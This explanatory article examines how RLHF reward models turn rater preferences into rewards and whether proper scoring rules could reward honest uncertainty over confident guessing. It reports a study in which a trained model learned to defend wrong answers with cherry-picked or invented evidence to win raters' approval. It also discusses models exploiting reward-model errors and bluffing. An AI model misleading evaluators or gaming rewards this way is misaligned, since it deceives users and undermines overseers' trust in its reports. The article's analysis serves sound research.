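# Can incentive-compatible elicitation make human feedback reward honest uncertainty?

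## How human ratings become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, using people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers pay raters to compare answers, fit a statistical model to the raters' choices, and then adjust the language model so that it produces more of what the raters chose. If raters tend to choose a confident guess over an honest "I don't know", training pushes the model towards guessing. Economists have studied how to design payments so that people earn the most by reporting what they actually believe, including their doubts. Some researchers now propose using such payments in RLHF. It is an open question whether paying raters to report honestly would produce models that admit doubt when they should.

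### From comparisons to a reward

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, which teaches it to respond to questions. This is the first of three steps described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). In the second, developers collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. In the third, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

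Human feedback usually takes the form of pairwise preference ratings, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from the PRISM dataset in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The rating records only that choice, so it doesn't show whether the rater preferred the answer for its correct name, its caution or its greater detail.

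To turn many such choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a hidden score r, and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The formula also gives the lead from the win rate. If raters choose A over B in 70% of comparisons, A's lead must be the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85.

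Raters cannot compare every answer a model might give, so developers train a reward model to predict the scores. It is typically a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each pair of answers in the data, training minimizes an error equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's choice. The error is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

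Only the differences between scores affect the choices a reward model predicts. Adding 10 to every score leaves those predictions unchanged, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the scale has no natural zero. Unlike a blank exam answer, which earns zero points by rule, "I don't know" has no fixed value in a reward model. Its score relative to a guess depends on how raters choose between the two. The same score also has to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so an answer's tone can make up for a lack of candor. *Lecture 8*, from the course accompanying Lambert's book, lists compressing these qualities into one number among the imperfections of preference data.

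In the last step, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model is only an approximation, so the language model may find answers that exploit its errors. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The training objective is the average reward minus τ times the drift, where τ sets the strength of the penalty and the drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

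Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives a closed-form solution to this objective, in which each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/τ). Suppose a model can either guess or abstain by replying "I don't know", and starts out doing each half the time. Suppose also that raters choose the guess in 70% of comparisons and the reward model learns this perfectly. With τ at 1, the trained model guesses 70% of the time. With τ at 0.5 it guesses 84% of the time, and with τ at 0.25, 97%. So a moderate preference among raters can lead the model to guess almost every time, depending on τ, a setting that has nothing to do with honesty. Whether raters prefer guesses in practice is an empirical question, though the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

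Lambert now treats RLHF as one component of this stage of training, alongside others such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check (of a mathematical result, say) supplies the reward. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but uses the same Bradley-Terry formula. AI models also supply some of the preference labels, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown. Still, paid human judgment remains in use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which the website ConductAtlas quotes, mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection".

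### What it means to be honestly uncertain

Stated confidence is the probability a person or model gives that their answer is right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. When calibration is perfect, 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. Calibration differs from knowledge, because two answerers can know the same amount and still differ widely in calibration.

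In a hypothetical test, two such answerers face 100 questions. Each one's favorite answer has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of the questions and a 20% chance on the other 40. The calibrated answerer states those probabilities, answers the 60 questions and says "I don't know" to the rest. The overconfident one claims to be 95% sure of everything and answers all 100. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. The table shows their expected results with different penalties for a wrong answer.

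| Answerer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 48 | 36 |
| Overconfident | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62 | 24 | −52 |

With no penalty the overconfident answerer scores higher, and the calibrated one would gain 8 points by guessing too. Any penalty above 0.25 reverses the order, because each penalty implies a confidence threshold, the probability of being right above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the threshold t in a test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. An answerer with probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With no penalty the threshold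 is zero, so even a wild guess loses no points. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%.

To be useful, stated confidence must be calibrated and also lower on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. An answerer who got 62 of 100 questions right and said "62%" to every one would be calibrated over the whole set, but those figures wouldn't help anyone tell the good answers from the bad. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if, at any stated threshold, it answers when its probability of being right exceeds the threshold and abstains otherwise. A tester can check for this by comparing error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence.

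A rule is incentive-compatible if truthful reporting earns the most in expectation, given the rule's assumptions. Payment schemes that look sensible can fail this test. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked raters how confident they were that a computer program was correct. A right verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75% confidence, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively. Answering "50%" earned $2. Under this scheme, a rater who is 60% sure earns an average of $5.80 by claiming certainty, $3.20 by claiming 75%, and $2 by answering 50%. Claiming certainty always pays the most, however weak the rater's leaning. Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage raters from staying at 50%, and they warned readers not to treat the reports as true probabilities. Strictly proper scoring rules are designed to avoid this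 problem, because their expected score is highest only when raters report their true belief.

### Where an incentive can act

Designers can build an incentive for honesty into the rater's pay, the form of the report, or the model's reward. Proposals often address only one of these, and success with one does not carry over to the others.

Much of the technical work on RLHF overlooks how raters are paid. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that the standard methods assume truthful feedback and ignore what raters stand to gain. Rawat notes that raters may instead be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Carelessness is probably a more common problem than dishonesty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that tired or unmotivated raters may default to preferring longer answers, and that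 a reward model then learns to reward length. Better pay rules might make raters more careful or make lying unprofitable.

When a form only asks which answer is better, a rater who is 55% sure that it is A and one who is 99% sure both tick A. Lambert describes other formats, including a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, an eight-point scale with no tie, and the thumbs up or down that many chatbots offer. But the developers who used the eight-point scale reduced its results to a binary choice before training the reward model, which is common practice. Meta did use the strength of each preference in training for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Even a fine-grained preference scale measures how much better one answer is than another, not the probability that an answer is correct. To learn about that probability, developers have to ask raters for it,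 or at least let them reply "unsure".

If answers can be checked, developers can change the model's reward without involving raters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which models earned a fixed reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *TruthRL* (2025), a training method with the same aim, uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). That penalty fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, so a developer who wants a more cautious model has to train with a different one.

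A further experiment by Wen and colleagues shows why honest raters do not guarantee an honest model. They trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. The reward model imitated the judgments of people who were told to do their best and had no time limit. After the training, a separate group of raters had three minutes to judge each answer and earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so an honest verdict was also the best-paid one. Yet on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 65% of its answers after training, up from 41% before. The model had hardly become more accurate, but it had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

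Nobody in that chain had a reason to lie. The raters reported what they believed, and the model still learned to produce text that people believe, so sincere raters are not enough. The result has limits. The model was small and is now old, and three minutes is a short time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The paid group's verdicts were also not used in training, so it remains unclear whether training on well-paid judgments would have gone better.

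Researchers who want training to reward honest doubt have proposed four broad approaches. The first is to ask raters or the model itself for stated confidence and score it against checked answers with a strictly proper scoring rule. The second, peer prediction, does not use checked answers and scores each rater's report by its statistical relation to other people's reports. The third is to check a small share of the ratings against trusted answers and base the raters' pay on the result. The fourth is to leave raters' incentives alone and repair the data or the reward model. *Users as Annotators* (2025) takes this approach by filtering and weighting the choices of anonymous users, for whom contracts and test questions are not feasible.

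## Do preference ratings punish honest doubt?

All four approaches are meant to address a suspicion that preference ratings reward guessing more than admitting doubt. Whether the ratings do so depends on how raters value an abstention compared with an error, and on how many errors they notice.

### The threshold that ratings imply

Let a right answer be worth 1, an abstention u, and an error that the rater notices w. An error that the rater misses looks like a right answer, so it is worth 1 too. If raters notice a share d of errors, a wrong answer earns dw + 1 − d on average. A guess with probability p of being right then earns

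p + (1 − p)(dw + 1 − d)

Guessing pays when this exceeds u. Solving for p gives the confidence threshold:

p > 1 − (1 − u) / (d(1 − w))

Suppose raters score an answer that seems right as 1, an abstention as 0 and an error they notice as −1. If they notice every error, a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%. If they notice 60% of errors, that threshold drops to about 17%. If they notice 30%, answering always scores better on average than abstaining. Even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0.4 on average, because raters miss the error 70% of the time.

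The table shows how the threshold also moves with the value of an abstention. A noticed error is worth −1 throughout.

| Share of errors noticed | Threshold if abstention is worth −0.5 | Threshold if abstention is worth 0 | Threshold if abstention is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 6% | 38% | 69% |
| 60% | always guess | 17% | 58% |
| 30% | always guess | always guess | 17% |

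The threshold depends only on d, the probability that a rater notices an error, and on the ratio of two reward gaps, so it doesn't matter that a reward model's scale has no natural zero. The first gap is between a right answer and an abstention, and the second is between a right answer and a noticed error. The Bradley-Terry formula converts win rates into these gaps. If raters choose a right answer over "I don't know" 90% of the time, the first gap is 2.20. If they choose it over a noticed error 95% of the time, the second is 2.94. With perfect detection, those ratings imply a threshold of about 25%. With 60% detection, guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining, even though these raters prefer "I don't know" to an error they can see.

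A heavier penalty could in principle make up for missed errors. If abstaining scores 0 and raters detect 60% of errors, a detected error would have to score about −2.3 to bring the threshold back to 50%. But in pairwise rating, nobody sets that penalty, since it results from the raters' choices. The calculation also treats the detection rate d as fixed, but raters may miss more errors in some kinds of answers than others.

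### How many errors raters notice

The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives a rough idea of d. Raters rejected 59% of the wrong answers at first, but only 35% once the model had learned to argue better. If an abstention scores 0 and a noticed error scores −1, then at the first rate guessing scores better on average than abstaining when the answer has more than about a 15% chance of being right. At the second rate, guessing always scores better on average.

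A confident tone can also lower d. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the texts, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers noticed too few factual errors overall and missed more in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

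The cautious texts also got the worst ratings for overall quality. Across all the texts, perceived assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues could not tell which caused which. The instructions told the models to sound unsure "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", regardless of how likely they were to be right. That kind of doubt carries no information, so raters may have been right to mark it down.

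In an earlier part of the same work, one group of crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other fault, and much more than a factual error did. If abstaining lowers the rating more than the average error does, the formula gives a threshold below zero, and guessing is always the better strategy. But these were writing tasks, where a refusal is seldom an honest admission of ignorance. The models also dated from 2023, and better-trained raters might catch more errors.

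### How raters treat hedged answers

A hedged answer, such as "I think it's Nouakchott", falls between a flat answer and an abstention. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, for hedges and for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. So the raters seem to have disliked doubt but not to have particularly liked emphatic certainty.

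People read a plain statement as a confident one. When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of a chatbot's answers, the participants relied on both plain and emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged.

The bias in the datasets was also small, and may partly reflect a preference for correct answers. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In the same researchers' tests of nine language models on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. A rater who cared only about correctness would therefore have rejected hedged answers more often than emphatic ones. To separate this preference from a dislike of hedging, researchers would have to vary the hedge and keep the answer the same.

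Newer evidence on raters is mixed. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a neural network to find the features that most often distinguish paired answers in seven datasets. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. Several of the features concern doubt, directness or refusal:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
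|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's circumstances | +1% (not significant) |

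The PRISM raters disliked strong opinions, but disliked refusals to give any opinion even more. In Community Alignment, "it depends" did no measurable harm. These results suggest raters' tolerance for doubt varies with the setting. They don't show how raters treat "I don't know" as a reply to a factual question, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. Some features also mix doubt with other things. The HH-RLHF feature includes evasion, and many of the refusals that LMArena users voted against were refusals to produce toxic content.

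People can make good use of hedges when they are penalized for errors. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants answered 50 hard questions about capital cities with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They gained 1 point for relying on a right answer, lost 1 for relying on a wrong one, and got 0 for choosing to look the answer up. They learned the result after each question. When the chatbot hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on emphatic answers 99% of the time and on hedged ones about 1% of the time.

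The payoffs in that game match those in the first example above, where every error is noticed. Raters usually don't act on the answer, and they may never learn that it was wrong. The experiment measured reliance, not preference, so the same people might still have picked the confident answer in a side-by-side comparison. But it suggests that any dislike of hedges comes partly from how rating is set up, which a payment rule could change.

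### What reward models learn

A small bias in the ratings can become a large one in the reward model. Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on the four datasets. They had it score replies to questions about capital cities, phrased in 30 common ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies corresponds to plain replies winning more than 99% of the time. In the raters' choices, hedged texts won 9% less often, which corresponds to a gap of less than 0.2. The comparison is loose, since short replies about capitals differ from the texts in the datasets, but the reward model clearly penalized hedges far more than the raters had.

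Experiments that hold the answer fixed give cleaner evidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse answers from a standard test for reward models and added a random confidence number to each, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same answer differed only in that number, the reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, for both better and worse answers. When the better answer had a low number and the worse answer had a high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

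Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores. Raters are therefore very unlikely to have directly taught the models to favor a 9 over a 2. The models probably generalized from confident wording, or from text they saw before preference training.

By 2026 reward models had improved in many ways, but this bias remained. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one that then led a major leaderboard, on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They phrased each answer both directly ("The answer is ...") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..."). In their view, a good reward model would rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong one.

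The reward models often violated this order. On average, they scored the right answer above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the right answer was hedged. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the oldest model, which was often close to chance anyway, to 30.6 points for the smallest of the newer models. On grade-school math problems, the leaderboard's top model scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong answer only 26.5% of the time. Given the same wrong answer in both forms, it scored the hedged form higher only 0.7% of the time.

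One exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored hedged wrong answers above direct ones 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong options. So reward models don't have to have this bias, and Fein and colleagues reduced it in all five models by altering their internal activations. They tested only questions with checkable answers, and did not measure how much of the bias a language model would pick up in training.

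Comparisons of language models before and after preference training suggest that it makes them express more confidence. Zhou and colleagues found that versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 produced more hedges than emphatic phrases before RLHF, and the reverse afterward. Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. The models trained on preferences gave mostly high ratings, while their predecessors used more of the scale. These models are several generations old, and training methods have changed since.

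A hedged answer still contains an answer, so a low score for hedging doesn't show how a reward model would score a bare "I don't know". *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains reward models to handle abstention in legal questions, using pairs of answers labeled by a fixed rule. An abstention ranks above any attempt if the supplied text is not enough to answer the question, and below an attempt if it is. A rater could follow the same rule, but would first have to work out whether the question was answerable, which takes more effort than judging how an answer reads.

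### Guessing that does not come from raters

Even perfect raters would not remove all of the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the tests used to compare language models also reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Because errors carry no penalty, a model raises its expected score by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right, even if the grader catches every error.

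Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale that may still score an abstention below a fair answer containing invented facts. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes four other well-known tests for the same reason: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. The incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, because a random pick among four options earns a quarter of a point on average.

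Test scores matter because developers use them to choose among models, data and training methods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrated the problem by testing a simple way to reduce errors. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed.

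The check reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, and the other three models' scores also rose. Kalai and colleagues therefore want test questions to include the scoring rule for errors and abstentions. Their experiment does not show how often developers have rejected such a check for this reason.

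The same incentive can enter training directly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically rewards only right answers, so an abstention gets no more reward than an error, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out. Because raters aren't involved, changing their pay would not affect this.

Some errors arise even earlier, when a model first learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training may or may not teach the model to abstain on those questions. Kalai and colleagues also list reinforcement learning from human feedback among the methods that have reduced false claims, including common misconceptions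 and conspiracy theories.

Once a model has learned to guess, telling it about a penalty may not be enough to stop it. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes a test of 11 leading models on school math, medicine and graduate-level science. The models were told the penalty for a wrong answer and could abstain. As the penalty rose from 1 to 100, they still almost never abstained, and their scores soon fell below what they would have earned by abstaining every time.

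The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the penalty for errors rose. Perhaps this was because the questions were about obscure facts, which a model either recalls or doesn't, whereas it can work towards some answer to a math problem. But the models still didn't abstain enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points.

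## The case for scoring stated confidence against checked answers

Supporters of scoring rules want to change the reward a model gets for each answer. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who guess on a multiple-choice test. If students also had to state how sure they were, and truthful statements gave the best average mark, bluffing would no longer help them. Similarly, a language model would give an answer and state its confidence. A checker would compare the answer with a trusted one, and a strictly proper scoring rule would turn the result and the stated confidence into a reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as training "honest communicators" instead of "good test-takers".

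Developers could use the same method with raters. A rater would state the probability that an answer is right instead of picking the better of two answers. The developer would later check the answer and base the rater's pay on how close the stated probability was to the result.

### Why the truth scores best

The two best-known strictly proper scoring rules are the Brier rule and the logarithmic rule. If c is the stated confidence that an answer is right, the scores are:

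Brier: −(1 − c)² if the answer is right, −c² if it is wrong

Logarithmic: ln c if the answer is right, ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

Zero is the best possible score under both. Some versions add a constant to avoid negative numbers, which doesn't affect the incentive.

| Stated confidence | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Logarithmic, right | Logarithmic, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
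| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | −0.0001 | −0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. A wrong answer given at 100% confidence gets a Brier score of −1, the lowest possible, but a logarithmic score of negative infinity.

To prove that honesty is the best policy under the Brier rule, suppose the answerer believes that the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected score from stating c is

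−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

Multiplying this out and regrouping gives

−(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't contain c, so the answerer can't affect it. The first term is zero when c equals p and negative otherwise, so the expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the belief. Any misreport lowers the expected score by the square of the difference between the two. Someone who is 60% sure expects a score of −0.24 if they say 60%, −0.33 if they say 90% and −0.40 if they say 100%.

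Squaring is essential. If the rule subtracted the plain distance between the stated confidence and the result, someone who is 60% sure would expect −0.48 from saying 60% and −0.40 from claiming certainty, so they would do better by overstating their confidence.

The same formula could set raters' pay. Under the payments that Wen and colleagues used, a rater who was only 60% sure did best by claiming certainty. If the pay were instead $9 minus $9 times the squared gap between stated confidence and result, that rater would expect to earn $6.84 by saying 60% and $5.40 by claiming certainty. But saying 50% would earn $6.75, only 9 cents less than the truth. Small misreports cost very little under the Brier rule, so it gives raters only a weak reason to work out whether they are 50% or 60% sure. But a rater who is 90% sure would expect to lose $1.44 by saying 50%.

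The proof assumes that the answerer aims for the highest expected score and that the stated confidence can't change the result of the check. People may not meet the first assumption, since many dislike risk. But reinforcement learning pushes a model towards a higher average reward, which is one reason these rules might suit models better than people.

### From weather forecasts to language models

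In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the quadratic score for grading forecasts such as a 70% chance of rain. In 1966 Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill studied such rules for exams in which students attach probabilities to the possible answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the 1966 work as the closest precedent for rewarding a language model's accuracy and calibration together. The statistician Leonard Savage developed a general theory of eliciting personal probabilities in 1971, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery gave the modern account in 2007.

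Gneiting and Raftery's central theorem describes every strictly proper rule by a curve that shows an honest answerer's expected score at each level of belief. The curve must be strictly convex, meaning that it bends upward everywhere. If the answerer's report stays fixed while the belief varies, the expected score follows a straight line that touches the curve where the report is honest. Because the curve bends upward, the line lies below it everywhere else, so a dishonest report always has a lower expected score than an honest one. The Brier rule's curve is −p(1 − p). A designer who wants to penalize misreports more heavily around some probability can choose a curve that bends more sharply there.

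Language models have already had some training on a proper scoring rule. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logarithmic score is the negative of cross-entropy loss, which developers minimize when a model first learns to predict text. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* (Frongillo and Waggoner) treats scoring rules and machine-learning loss functions as the same mathematical object. According to Kalai and colleagues, models at this stage show forms of calibration. Supporters can therefore argue that scoring rules would restore an incentive that later training removes. But the early incentive applies to predicting the next word, and a model can do this well without being able to state how likely its answer is to be right.

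### From a penalty for mistakes to stated confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose an error penalty of t/(1 − t) points at a confidence threshold of t. This penalty only requires the model to decide whether to answer, not to state a probability.

With the confidence threshold t at 0.75, a correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. If the probability p of being correct is 0.6, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so abstaining is better. If p is 0.9, answering scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, so it is better to answer.

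An equivalent rule gives t points for abstaining and none for a mistake. In the same example, abstaining always scores 0.75, while answering scores 0.6 on average in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because its incentive is easier to understand.

Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. OpenAI's guidance for its own models only ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users seldom state a threshold. Even if they did, a single threshold would reveal little about the model's confidence. At a threshold of 0.75, a model answers whether it is 76% or 99% sure. If the model states its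 confidence, each user can apply their own threshold afterward.

The two methods are closely related, because averaging the penalty over all possible thresholds produces a scoring rule for stated confidence. If a model gives an answer with stated confidence c, a user whose threshold t is below c accepts it, and the model scores 1 if the answer is correct and −t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. A user with a higher threshold treats the answer as an abstention, and the model scores 0. The average over users gives threshold t the weight 2(1 − t). These weights add up to 1 and favor users with low thresholds.

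If the answer is right, the average is

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

If the answer is wrong, the factor 1 − t cancels, and the average is

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

The result is the Brier score plus 1 point for a right answer. Tan and colleagues credit this reward to Damani and colleagues, who proved that it encourages both accuracy and calibration. Wu and colleagues found that training with a randomly chosen threshold for each question worked poorly, then averaged over the thresholds instead. They put the penalty on a scale from −1 to 1 and weighted every threshold equally, which gives an equivalent reward.

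Under this reward, a model that is right with probability p and states confidence c earns p² − (c − p)² on average. The first term grows as the model becomes more accurate, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. At p = 0.6, an honest report earns an average of 0.36, while claiming 90% earns 0.27. The 0.09 difference comes from users with thresholds between 60% and 90%, who accept an answer they would have been better off without. The extra point for a right answer also matters, because the Brier rule alone would give its top score to a deliberately absurd answer stated with 0% confidence.

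Tan and colleagues prove that any continuous weighting works, provided that every threshold has some weight and the averages are finite. The choice of weights determines which misreports reduce the expected reward most. If every threshold in the original penalty has equal weight, a right answer scores c and a wrong one scores c + ln(1 − c). At p = 0.6, claiming 90% then reduces the expected reward by 0.25 and claiming 30% reduces it by 0.08, whereas under the Brier-based reward either claim reduces it by 0.09. A developer who considers overconfidence worse than underconfidence might prefer equal weights. Wu and colleagues also derive a logarithmic rule by giving the most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

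None of these rewards encourages a model to say only "I don't know". That reply earns 0, while any answer with some chance of being right has a positive expected reward if the model reports its confidence honestly. The model does best by giving its guess and saying it has, say, a 20% chance of being right. To get abstentions, a developer would need to hide answers below some confidence threshold or leave users to ignore them.

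### When a rater's verdict stands in for the truth

Many of the answers that people judge in RLHF have no answer key. Developers could still ask a rater whether each answer is right and score the model's confidence against the rater's verdict. The scoring rule would remain strictly proper, but it would reward the model for reporting the probability that the rater judges the answer right, rather than the probability that it is right.

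Suppose raters approve 20% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones. An answer with probability p of being right then has a chance of approval of

0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.75p

At p = 0.30 this comes to 0.425, so a model maximizes its expected score by stating 42.5%. The table also shows what happens if raters still reject 5% of right answers but approve 65% of wrong ones, the rate that Wen and colleagues measured after their model had learned to argue better.

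| True chance of being right | Best report if raters approve 20% of wrong answers | Best report if raters approve 65% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 65% |
| 30% | 42.5% | 74% |
| 60% | 65% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

With the more careful raters, the best report is too high whenever the true chance is below 80% and slightly too low above that. The errors are largest for the answers that most need a warning. A user who wants at least an even chance of a right answer would accept some answers with only a 40% chance of being right.

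A calibration test that used the same raters would not reveal the problem. Raters would approve 42.5% of the answers the model gave with 42.5% confidence, so the model would look perfectly calibrated. Only checking those answers against the truth would show that 30% were right.

The extra point for a right answer is also given for approval instead. A model that honestly reports its chance of approval earns the square of that chance, on average. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.18 with the careful raters and 0.55 with the easily persuaded ones. A model could therefore triple its reward by learning to argue more convincingly, without becoming more accurate.

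### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often raters err, they can remove this bias. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, show how to turn any strictly proper rule into one that works with unreliable verdicts. Let S₁ and S₀ be the scores that the stated confidence would earn if the answer were truly right or truly wrong. Let a be the share of wrong answers that raters approve, and b the share of right answers that they reject. The surrogate score is

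if the rater approves: [(1 − a)S₁ − bS₀] / (1 − a − b)

if the rater rejects: [(1 − b)S₀ − aS₁] / (1 − a − b)

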